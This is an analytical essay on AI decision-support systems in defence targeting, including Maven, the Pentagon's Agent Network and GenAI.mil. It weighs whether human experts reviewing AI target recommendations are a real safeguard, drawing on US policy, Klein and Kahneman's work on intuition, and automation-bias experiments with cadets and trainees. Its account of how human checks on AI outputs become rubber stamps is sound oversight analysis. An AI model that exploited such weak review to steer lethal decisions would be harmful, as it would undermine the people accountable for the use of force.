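# Professional judgement and expertise as a safeguard in AI-assisted defence decisions

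## How AI recommendations reach defence decision-makers

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends an identification, a target or a plan, which a person may accept or reject. Armed forces use such systems to pick out vehicles in satellite images, summarise intelligence reports, rank possible targets and draft plans. These systems differ from autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. With a decision-support system, a person still decides whether the software's output leads to the use of force, and governments that field these systems cite that person's role when responding to concerns about machine error.

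Most of the public evidence comes from the United States. CNN's Lyngaas reported in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that American forces used AI more in the 2026 war with Iran than in any earlier conflict.

### From sensor to commander

In an invented example, a satellite photographs a long vehicle parked under trees in a valley. Twenty years ago an analyst would have had to find it by eye. Today a detection model, a program that has learned from labelled images what launchers, tanks and lorries look like from above, searches the image first. It marks the vehicle, attaches a label such as "missile launcher" and scores how well the vehicle fits that label, based on its resemblance to the training images. The score does not show whether a family has taken shelter beside the vehicle or whether striking it would serve any purpose.

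The detection then goes to an intelligence analyst, who compares it with other evidence, such as intercepted signals, earlier pictures of the same spot and reports from people on the ground. AI now helps with this step too. People familiar with US operations told Lyngaas that tools such as Claude sifted satellite and signals data in the Iran war and flagged potential targets far faster than any human could. Claude, made by Anthropic, is a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to answer in ordinary language.

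The next people involved are the staff, the officers who prepare a commander's decisions. Each staff section keeps a running estimate, a constantly updated assessment of its own part of the situation, such as enemy movements or fuel. The staff use these estimates to develop courses of action, the alternative plans they present to the commander. For the vehicle in the valley, they might propose a strike, specifying the weapon, the time and the estimated harm to civilians, or they might propose only watching it.

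Software can also draft courses of action. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security commentary site, described a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system produced courses of action in less than a minute, with a viability rating of 97 per cent. Human planners took about 19 minutes and reached 48 per cent. But the vendor had cleaned and standardised the data beforehand, and "viable" meant roughly that a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. One operator called the output an "80 percent solution", and experienced planners still had to catch the hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some options unworkable.

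A legal adviser reviews the proposed strike. In US forces this is a judge advocate, a military lawyer serving inside the command. The law of armed conflict obliges commanders to keep civilian casualties as low as feasible, whatever technology they use. The adviser tells the commander whether the strike meets that duty. The commander then approves the strike, rejects it or asks for more information. Approval here means formally authorising a recommendation, however much or little thought went into it.

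Software now does the first search, much of the comparison and part of the planning, while people still provide the legal advice and authorisation. But the commander's choice depends on all these earlier steps. A target that the detection model missed may never reach the headquarters. A wrong label can pass from the detection into the analyst's summary and then into the staff's plan, so the commander could mistake one repeated error for three separate confirmations.

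### Maven, Agent Network and GenAI.mil

The best-known system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, now supplied by the contractor Palantir, which combines data from many sources in one program. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone video with software. In a March 2026 video, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed the system identifying possible targets and queuing them for military leaders to consider. He said staff had previously done this work in eight or nine separate systems, moving detections along by hand.

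The most frequently quoted figure for the saving in staff comes from Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In a 2024 study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, she reported that about 20 people using Maven could match the output of a targeting cell that had needed about 2,000 during Operation Iraqi Freedom, the war that began in 2003. The comparison does not show whether the 20 make as few mistakes as the 2,000 did. Many of the 2,000 presumably copied data between systems, and losing that work does no harm. Others did checking that now falls to the 20 people or to the software.

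US forces used this way of working at scale in the war with Iran. Michael Kurilla, the retired general who ran US Central Command until 2025, said that the command had built a system able to handle more than a thousand targets every 24 hours, and that his successor was using it against Iran. According to Главком's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian summary of Washington Post reporting, American forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about a thousand targets in the first 24 hours of the war. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. The number of reviewers is not public, but if a team of 20 worked in two equal shifts, for example, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's time.

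Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, described a smaller role for AI. He said in November 2026 that developing targets still relied less on AI than on intelligence reports, satellite imagery and other human-led work, as reported in *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon's Emil Michael Says*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. His account may be compatible with those that give AI a larger role, since software can flag a thousand candidate targets while people do most of the work on those that go forward. Michael may also have had a reason to play down AI's role, because the Pentagon had not yet released its findings on the February strike that hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab.

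In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a further step, Agent Network, which is made up of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Defense One (2026) reported that the agents will continuously scan intelligence feeds and operational networks and offer commanders targeting options "within seconds". They will also recommend courses of action, and their first uses include predictive targeting, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the office in charge of the project, described its range as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", the kill chain being the steps from finding a target to striking it. The Pentagon renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, according to a press release reposted by Soldier Systems (2026). A Pentagon press release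 said that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", but the software could still determine which options a commander sees and in what order.

GenAI.mil has far more users and is meant for everyday work. This internal platform gives all the department's employees access to commercial language models. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, put the number of users at 1.5 million. In August the department added ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot, for document-heavy planning and logistics work. These plans exclude Anthropic, which the Pentagon labelled a national security threat earlier in the year after the company insisted on limits to the military use of its models. Little of the work done on GenAI.mil leads to a strike. But an officer can paste a model's summary of an intelligence report into a briefing, and the commander may not know that a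 language model determined what was left out.

### What official policy requires

The central American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper, the US government called the word flexible because, it argued, no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. The directive is more concrete in requiring the armed services to test the weapons under realistic conditions, set up training and doctrine for each system, and design controls that a trained operator can readily understand.

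The directive applies to weapons and excludes autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". On an ordinary reading, a program is not a weapon if it analyses imagery and recommends a target to a headquarters, which then sends a piloted aircraft. Much advisory software falls outside the directive, although the boundary is somewhat blurred because the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons whose own software cues possible targets to an operator.

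The law of armed conflict still binds commanders who use such software, and under the department's 2020 AI ethical principles, personnel should exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in using any AI. But the principles are only a few sentences long and do not include the senior review or training programme that the directive sets out for weapons.

The directive is also under revision. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asking, among other things, how the new version would prevent friendly-fire incidents arising from decision-support systems' targeting recommendations. The deadline passed in early September. The Pentagon had still not published a new version by the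 end of that month, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian account of Washington Post reporting, and no news of its release had appeared by early December. The 2023 text is therefore still the latest public version.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is a non-binding international text that covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. It says states should train the people who use military AI, or who approve its use, to understand what the systems can and cannot do, so that they make judgements suited to the context and are less at risk of automation bias.

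Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. In the wooded valley, an officer with this bias accepts the software's label "missile launcher" although the vehicle is a timber lorry. Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting a machine's advice when it should be followed. An officer with this aversion ignores the software's correct warning that there are civilians next to the vehicle.

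Since January 2026, American policy has emphasised speed. The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of that month has three strands: warfighting, intelligence and "enterprise operations", according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. A memo issued the same month said the department would become "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components".

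In April the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine without publishing it. Bloomberg obtained the text, and its account appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates each action, and envisages later systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. In September, at United Nations talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, American and Russian delegates succeeded in removing a draft clause that would have required a person to verify AI-identified targets before a strike, Adevărul reported.

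It is harder to establish how far practice follows the existing guidance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four of the ten said that their project's requirements did not align with the department's 2021 tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The division that helps to teach the tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, so the survey is better evidence of patchy attention to the guidance than of any particular failure in the field.

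Officials respond to these doubts by saying that humans decide. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee in the spring of 2026, adding that AI was not making lethal decisions. That could be true of every strike without protecting anyone, because a person with a few minutes, a polished recommendation and no means of telling a launcher from a timber lorry still makes a decision by pressing the button. Whether the requirement of human judgement protects anyone depends on what that person knows and is able to do.

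## What professional judgement is and how it differs from approval

Expertise is skill and knowledge in a particular task, which a person gains through long practice with feedback. Professionals exercise professional judgement when they use their expertise, under professional duties, to decide a case that rules or calculations do not settle.

The long vehicle under the trees illustrates both expertise and judgement. An analyst who has studied thousands of satellite images, and found out each time whether the label was right, has expertise in telling missile launchers from timber lorries. That expertise does not extend to predicting whether the launcher's crew will fire tomorrow. Software can calculate how far a given bomb's fragments will fly, so nobody needs judgement for that. But no calculation settles whether to strike while a family may be sheltering beside the vehicle. That decision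 needs the judgement of a commander, who has duties to the law, the government and the soldiers whom the launcher threatens.

### What makes the military a profession

The standard account comes from the political scientist Samuel Huntington's 1957 book *The Soldier and the State*, which Foster (2024) excerpts at length in *The Profession of Arms*. Huntington held that a profession has expertise, responsibility and "corporateness", its members' sense of being a group apart from lay people. The officer's expertise is "the management of violence", a phrase he borrowed from Harold Lasswell. It covers organising and training a force, planning its activities and directing it in combat. Responsibility means that officers may use this skill only for purposes that society approves, which for Huntington distinguishes a professional from someone who is merely skilled at the same work.

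The British general Sir John Hackett, who lectured on the subject in 1962, thought Lasswell's phrase imprecise and preferred "the ordered application of force in the resolution of a social problem". Under both definitions, an officer's skill lies in directing force towards an end. An officer therefore gives up little of this professional skill by having software search images, but a great deal by letting it choose what to strike.

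In *The Profession of Arms*, a chapter of a handbook for American officers, Swain and Pierce (2017) treat discretion as central to a profession. They argue that society lets a profession's members apply special knowledge at their own discretion because it trusts them to do so reliably and honourably. If rules dictated every answer, society would need only clerks to look up the answers. Similarly, the Australian Defence Force's doctrine publication *Character in the Profession of Arms* (2023) describes doctrine as authoritative but requiring "judgement in application".

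The first edition of Australia's senior doctrine publication, *Australian Military Power* (2021), did not define the profession of arms, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. The Australian article *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World* quotes the current definition, which refers to people skilled in "the ethical application and exercise of lethal force". Huntington listed responsibility alongside expertise, whereas the Australian wording makes ethics part of the skill itself, so an officer who hits every target but misjudges the harm to civilians is doing the job badly.

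These accounts describe what officers as a body ought to have, but they do not show that any particular officer has it, and rank is weak evidence. In *The Challenges to the Australian Army Profession*, a lecture he gave as Australia's Chief of Army, Stuart (2024) conceded that most of his army's courses depend on attendance and participation rather than grades. Some soldiers and officers can serve for years without any further professional assessment, whereas law and medicine require one every year. A colonel's rank confers the authority to approve a strike, but it does not show that the colonel can read a satellite image or estimate how many people are in a building.

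Stuart also said that his army, like most, has almost no serving members with experience of protracted large-scale combat. In May 2026 the Australian Army (2026) announced the findings of a review of its profession, including that its expertise had become disconnected from the realities of war. Armies seldom admit such weaknesses, so these admissions carry some weight, although a chief who wants longer training has a motive to stress them.

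Sometimes a whole profession has no expertise in a new task. After 1945 no officer had experience of using nuclear weapons to deter a war, and Swain and Pierce describe how civilian economists, game theorists and political scientists came to write the classic texts on nuclear strategy. Reviewing hundreds of machine-generated targets a day may also be a new task, and twenty years in an older kind of headquarters may only partly prepare an officer for it.

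### How experienced people decide quickly

Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist of war, used the term *coup d'œil*, French for "glance", for the ability to see at once what a situation requires, when an ordinary mind would miss it or reach it only after long reflection. He paired this ability with the determination to act on what one has seen. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, stress that Clausewitz allowed for some inborn talent but thought that education, experience and repeated practice develop the ability. On that reading, *coup d'œil* is a form of expertise. However, the description offers little help in distinguishing a commander who has it from one who is merely confident.

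*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988), a study for the US Army, reports interviews with 26 firefighters, averaging 23 years' experience, about difficult incidents they had commanded. It examines 156 points at which a commander could have acted differently. Fewer than 12 per cent showed any sign that the commander had compared two or more options. In over 80 per cent, the commander had recognised a familiar type of situation and known what to do in it.

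These interviews led to the recognition-primed decision model, which Klein (1997) sets out in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*. A commander arriving at a house fire recognises the kind of fire it is, and so has a sense of which signs matter, what should happen next, which goals are realistic and what the usual response would be. If the commander expects the flames to die down when the water reaches them and they don't, he or she looks for another explanation of what is burning and where. Once the situation makes sense, the commander imagines carrying out the usual response in this particular building. If it would work, the crew goes in. If the commander spots a flaw, he or she tries to repair the plan, and turns to the next most usual response only if the repair fails. The commander therefore chooses the first plan that works, which may not be the best one.

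Under the model, an expert's first idea is usually a good one. Klein and others tested this on 16 skilled chess players, who each looked at four difficult positions and said aloud the first move that occurred to them. Grandmasters had judged 20 of the 124 legal moves worth playing, about one in six. Of the players' 64 first moves, 41 were among those 20, or nearly two in three, which is far better than chance, but the rest were poor.

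The firefighter study is better evidence of how experienced commanders decide than of how often they are right. The commanders were recalling events, sometimes months later. They rarely saw themselves as choosing between options, so the researchers had to infer the alternatives. Klein found the same pattern in military settings. In real air-defence incidents aboard US Navy cruisers with the Aegis combat system, officers compared options less than 5 per cent of the time.

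According to Klein, recognition suits experienced people who have little time and face shifting conditions and unclear goals. Comparing options is better when people must justify the choice to others, reconcile different priorities, find the best answer or work through complex calculations. When a headquarters plans a strike days ahead, a legal adviser will want reasons and the staff sections will have different priorities, so Klein's work does not support a commander approving the strike on a hunch.

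A software recommendation also changes the order in which a commander works. In Klein's model, the commander first assesses the situation, and the first option comes from that assessment. When software supplies the option, the commander can skip the assessment and begin by asking whether the proposal would work. A careful officer may go back and assess the situation, but the procedure does not require it, and experiments on reviewers are needed to show how often people do.

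### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Klein admired experts, while Daniel Kahneman, another psychologist, had spent much of his career showing how badly they can err. After several years of argument they found that they mostly agreed, and in 2009 they published the result as *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. The paper treats intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up something stored in memory and the answer comes to mind without deliberate reasoning. Everyone has intuitions, but an intuition counts as skilled only if two conditions hold. First, the environment must contain observable cues that are reliably connected with what is true or what happens next. Second, the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

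Nurses in intensive care units for newborn babies meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not say how. By asking them about particular cases, researchers identified the signs they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and turned them into a course for new nurses. Jon Macaskill, a retired Navy SEAL commander, made a common claim about combat when he told Military Times in July 2026 that doctrine and databases cannot fully capture what veterans know, and that their judgement leaves with them. The nurses' example suggests he is right that experts cannot write down everything they know unprompted, but a good interviewer can perhaps recover more of it than he implies.

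People can also learn the wrong lesson from practice. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who correctly predicted which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

People cannot tell skilled intuitions from unskilled ones by how certain they feel. Kahneman and Klein found that confidence often depends on how well pieces of information fit together, regardless of their quality, so flimsy, repetitive evidence can make a person very sure. Expertise also varies across the tasks within a job. Auditors who are good at checking accounts receivable, for example, may be much worse at spotting fraud. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report a consensus since the 1990s that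 expertise in decisions exists but emerges only under specifiable conditions.

Professional judgement includes intuition, but also noticing when a case does not fit any familiar pattern, and then slowing down or asking someone who knows more. Kahneman and Klein count noticing such cases as a mark of real expertise.

Some military tasks meet the two conditions much better than others. Aircraft recognition meets both well, because a bomber's outline stays the same from day to day and an instructor can tell the trainee the right answer within seconds. Kahneman and Klein, drawing on a review by the psychologist James Shanteau, list photo interpreters among the occupations with real expertise. Decoys and unfamiliar models weaken the cues, and an interpreter who has seen only real aircraft has had no practice at spotting decoys.

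Air-defence warning is a harder case. A crew has to tell from course, speed, height and radio silence whether an approaching aircraft is about to attack. Some of these cues are dependable, because an attacker has to come within range. But real attacks are rare, so crews practise mostly in simulators, where the designers have decided what an attack looks like. A real enemy will also try to look harmless. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser and one of the most advanced ships in the US Navy, shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake. An experienced crew deserves trust when the situation resembles realistic exercises it has done, and much less otherwise.

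Part of weighing civilian harm is estimating how many people a strike would hurt. Washing lines, parked cars and the time of day are useful cues, but an officer learns to read them only if somebody later finds out who was inside the building. A drone cannot see bodies under a collapsed roof. A commander who hears of no casualties may therefore conclude that the estimate was sound when it was badly wrong, and make the next one with more confidence but no more skill.

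The other task is to decide whether the expected harm is too great for the military gain. No later event can show that the answer was correct, so practice with feedback cannot build skill here as it does for photo interpreters. Shanteau's review placed court judges, who also weigh competing considerations, among the occupations in which experienced people performed poorly. Long experience of weighing such harm is not enough by itself to justify deference, but a professional can still know the law, treat like cases alike and give reasons that others can examine.

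Expert judgement is least reliable in forecasting an adversary's intentions, at least over long periods, and this is the main challenge to the case for relying on experts. The political psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about fifteen years studying experts' long-term forecasts of political and economic events, and published the results in 2005. Kahneman and Klein report that the experts predicted political events no more accurately than untrained newspaper readers. Their education, long careers and extensive knowledge, which are much of what governments point to when they promise that seasoned professionals will decide, gave them no advantage at this task.

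Kahneman and Klein attribute Tetlock's result to the task. They argue that large-scale history is too complex to forecast, so there are no regular cues to learn and better training would not help. If they are right, Tetlock's result is a strong argument against extending expertise to questions such as whether a government will go to war within five years, but not against expertise in general. It also gives no reason to expect much from a machine on those questions. Where cues are weak but real, however, statistical formulas often beat experts, which bears on whether a more accurate machine should decide alone.

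Short-term forecasting is easier to learn because there are often signs to observe and the outcome is soon known. A brigade that plans to cross a river tonight has to move its bridging equipment first, and by morning everyone knows whether it crossed. Kahneman and Klein note that intelligence analysts tend to get ample feedback on short-term judgements, while feedback on long-term ones is late, sparse and ambiguous. They think this breeds overconfidence, since an analyst who has been right about troop movements all month may feel just as sure about the enemy's plans for next year. Shanteau lists intelligence analysts among the poor performers. When software flags a man as a target because of what he supposedly intends, a reviewer's own sense of his intentions is a weak check unless it concerns the next few hours and observable things.

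### A mistake by trained soldiers

Good soldiers make terrible mistakes, even in tasks they have practised for years. In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers, an elite infantry force, in the mountains of Khowst in Afghanistan. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recounts that they were twenty hours into a firefight and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers, looking through powerful scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were hurt, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

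Ramos made a judgement rather than rubber-stamping a decision. He had training, several sources of information and the power to say no, but his judgement was wrong. Exhaustion may have contributed, as may the way the evidence fitted together. Once the intercepts indicated that the enemy was nearby, the snipers and gunners had a reason to see anyone who moved as an enemy. If they did, their three reports were worth less than three independent observations. Kahneman and Klein expect people to be overconfident in that situation.

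Ramos concludes that machines may inform such decisions but must never make them in close ground combat. His story supports only part of this. He grants that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. One human error also cannot show how often a machine would have erred on the same ridge.

### When approval amounts to judgement

Ramos's decision was a judgement that turned out badly. An officer can also approve a correct recommendation without looking at it. The result is good, but the officer contributed nothing to it and would have approved a wrong recommendation just as readily. In *From aye, aye to AI*, John Harvey, a retired Australian air marshal with a doctorate in computer science, warns of the human who "ratifies a decision they never had to understand". He argues that working out a decision from doctrine makes an officer reconstruct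 the circumstances. A language model can return a yes or a no without anyone doing that work. Harvey thinks an assistant could instead be built to set out its assumptions and make the user justify a choice.

Approval amounts to judgement when four conditions hold. The person must be competent in the task, have information that does not come from the software, have time to use that information, and have the authority to refuse. These conditions do not guarantee a right answer, as the Rangers' case shows. But if any of them is missing, there is little reason to expect the person to catch the software's mistakes.

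Competence here means expertise in the subject of the recommendation. People often confuse it with AI literacy, which is knowing how AI software works and where it tends to fail. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World* argues that officers need both. An officer who has learned that detection models confuse long vehicles will rightly doubt the label "missile launcher", but it takes someone who knows launchers to resolve the doubt. A skilled image analyst with no AI literacy may take a score of 97 per cent to mean that the strike is 97 per cent certain to be right. One person will rarely be competent in every part of a recommendation. A commander can rely on an image analyst for the vehicle and a lawyer for the law, provided they have done their own checks and the commander understands what they report.

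The same article gives an example of independent information from the Australian artillery. Gunners let a computer generate firing data because it is faster, but before they fire, someone must verify the data by hand against maps and safety traces, which are drawings of the area where rounds may safely land. This check can catch an error because neither the map nor the trace came from the computer's calculation. In the wooded valley example, the reviewer would need at least the original image, and preferably data from a different sensor or a report from someone who has seen the vehicle. Even a well-written language model summary of the first detection would add no independent information.

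Authority to refuse has to exist in practice as well as in the regulations. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World* proposes a rule that commanders must be able to "explain, challenge, and override AI decisions", and recommends drills that make overriding a habit, so that it no longer takes courage. A reviewer with the authority to refuse still has many reasons not to use it if approving takes one click, rejecting requires writing a page, and a superior counts targets per day.

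Whether reviewers have enough time can partly be calculated. In a hypothetical headquarters, software produces 1,000 recommendations in a 12-hour shift and ten people review them. Working without a break, they have 120 hours between them, or 7.2 minutes per recommendation. Suppose a proper check takes 30 minutes, because the reviewer has to open the original image, compare it with older ones, look for signs of civilians and consult another source. The ten reviewers can then check 240 recommendations, leaving 760 unchecked. Checking all 1,000 would take 500 hours, which would require 42 reviewers.

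Experts may not always need half an hour, because the time depends on the task and on what they can see. Klein reports that fireground commanders made more than 80 per cent of their decisions in less than a minute, but they were standing in front of the fire and could look wherever they liked. A reviewer starts with what the software displays and has to find the rest. A photo interpreter with a sharp picture of a familiar aircraft may need only seconds, so 7.2 minutes would be plenty. To learn whether a family sleeps in a building, somebody may have to watch it for days.

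If 50 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, reviewers who checked 240 at random and caught every error among them would find 12 on average and miss 38. They could find more by starting with the doubtful cases, but if they rely on the software's own scores to identify those cases, errors with high scores will go unexamined. The commander could also hold back the other 760 until someone has reviewed them, which slows the operation, or find another 32 competent reviewers, which may take years. Approving the 760 without review takes no time and still puts a human signature on each one.

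## Whether experts catch the machine's errors

One common argument for keeping experts in AI-assisted targeting is that they will catch the machine's mistakes. It depends on four premises:

1. The machine sometimes makes a wrong recommendation.
2. An expert can recognise a wrong recommendation.
3. The expert uses that ability and does not simply defer to the machine.
4. Overrides that correct the machine do more good than mistaken overrides do harm.

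The argument that expertise is a safeguard depends on all four premises. An override is a human decision to reject or change the machine's recommendation. An expert who overrides every bad target recommendation but also rejects a third of the good ones may leave the force worse off than the software alone would.

### Which errors a reviewer can see

Few people dispute that AI systems make mistakes. Object-detection software performs worse when the battlefield looks different from its training images, and an enemy can exploit this. Small stickers on a stop sign can cause a self-driving car to misread it, as Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues note in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*.

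Reviewers can catch only the errors they do not share. If a tarpaulin makes a timber lorry look like a missile launcher to both the software and the analyst, the analyst's review of the same picture will not catch the error. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), a mathematical paper, therefore includes a separate term for the correlation between human and machine errors.

The reviewer also has to be good at the task. In one experiment, people saw a machine's prediction and then gave the final answer. When they sorted photographs of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and the software 73 per cent, but people using the software reached 90 per cent. When they looked for fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, little better than chance. The software again scored 73 per cent, and people using it scored 69, so their overrides made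 the result worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves, and these results fit that explanation.

In experiments that Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues ran in 2024, trained people made mistakes without noticing. Trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy played the gunner of a remotely controlled weapon protecting a reconnaissance party. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, carrying either a weapon or something harmless, and either clicked a mouse to shoot or held fire. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had correct labels of the kind vision software produces, some had wrong labels and some had none. In the first round, 54 trainees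 saw sharp footage, and the labels made no difference. The researchers suspected the pictures were too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred the clips for a second round with 27 other trainees.

The trainees decided correctly in 78 per cent of the sharp clips and 69 per cent of the blurred ones. An unusually shaped camera caused many of the errors. In the researchers' model of the sharp clips, trainees who saw a stranger in military clothing with a wrong label had a 94 per cent chance of deciding correctly if the stranger held a rifle, but only 32 per cent if the stranger held the camera. At that rate, they would have shot about two in three such strangers holding the camera. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues interpret another part of their data as a sign that trainees hesitated to fire, but these estimates suggest the opposite. Most trainees were also confident in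 their wrong decisions, and their confidence was higher with the blurred footage than with the sharp.

The labels, right or wrong, had no statistically significant effect in either round, meaning one too large to be easily explained by chance. But the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. In the blurred clips with a rifle and military clothing, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 90 per cent with a correct label, 87 per cent with a wrong one and 70 per cent with none.

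Many trainees said they stopped trusting the labels after seeing the first mistake. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a shorter article on the same experiments, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues add that the briefing had warned participants of possible labelling errors, and that people tend to trust their own eyes over an unfamiliar tool. These trainees did not defer to the machine, but they also ignored labels that could have identified the odd object as a camera.

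### How often people defer

Researchers can measure automation bias by having people answer a question, giving them a machine's advice and then letting them change their answers. Horowitz and Kahn did this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Participants had to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. They then received advice, right or wrong at random, which the researchers attributed to either an algorithm or a human analyst.

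Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI had about a 20 per cent chance of switching their answer after seeing the algorithm's suggestion. The chance was 25 per cent for those with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI seems to produce more reliance on it than either very little or a lot. Skill at the task also mattered. People who had got every practice round right switched 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got them all wrong.

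However, switching answers is not always a mistake. The average participant was right in 53 per cent of the practice rounds, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice. Horowitz and Kahn thought the public could fairly stand in for the military personnel who would do this job. That is doubtful for aircraft recognition, because practice with feedback builds expertise in it.

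In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people of about the same age from the nine-country survey. They measured automation bias using only advice from the algorithm and only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 per cent), compared with 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent) for the survey group.

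Those percentages understate the danger of wrong advice because they include trials in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues also analysed the trials with wrong advice separately, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. They estimated that the cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. In about one in twelve of these trials, even the cadets gave up a correct answer that they could have checked by eye.

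This is the most direct evidence so far on automation bias in a military group, and it is encouraging, but it does not show what experience adds, because cadets are students rather than officers with years of practice. The two surveys were also three years apart, and chatbots came into wide use between them. The cadets were volunteers who received a small amount of course credit, and 45 per cent of those invited took part.

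Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the study did not isolate training as the cause. The cadets differed from the public in their selection by West Point, their military and AI education, and perhaps how hard they tried. They were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds right against 52 per cent for the public. But once the researchers controlled for group, neither practice scores nor knowledge of AI predicted who followed wrong advice.

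The test may also overstate how well all participants catch errors, since they had to commit to an answer before they heard the advice. A commander who receives a finished target recommendation has usually not committed to an answer first.

### What the 44 per cent "aversion" figure counts

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 per cent of the public's, and conclude that both groups were more likely to discount right advice than to accept wrong advice. The figures cannot support that conclusion because they appear to include trials in which the participant already agreed with the algorithm. A cadet who identified an aircraft as friendly, received the same answer from the algorithm and did not change it would count as averse.

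Kahn and colleagues describe selecting trials in which the advice contradicted the cadet's first answer, but their total of 516 must also include trials in which cadet and algorithm agreed. The 236 cadets each did five easy rounds, with algorithmic advice in 44 per cent of them, which would produce about 519 trials, counting both agreement and disagreement. The researchers concede that their measure cannot fully separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

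The advice was right in about half of the 516 trials, or 258, and the cadets kept their first answer in 229 of those. If they were right at first as often as in practice, 77 per cent of the time, they had nothing to correct in about 199 of the 258. That leaves about 59 trials in which the algorithm's advice could have corrected a mistake, and the cadets accepted it in about 29. By this estimate, they turned down about half of the good corrections, while the public turned down about four in five. Algorithm aversion would then be a real problem among the cadets, but a smaller one than among the public. The estimate is rough because it assumes that practice scores carry over to rounds with a time limit.

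### Experienced reviewers and better machines

Some of the most worrying evidence about experienced professionals comes from medicine. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), radiologists read breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Their accuracy was normally about 80 per cent but fell to between 20 and 45 per cent when the suggestions were wrong. More experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell.

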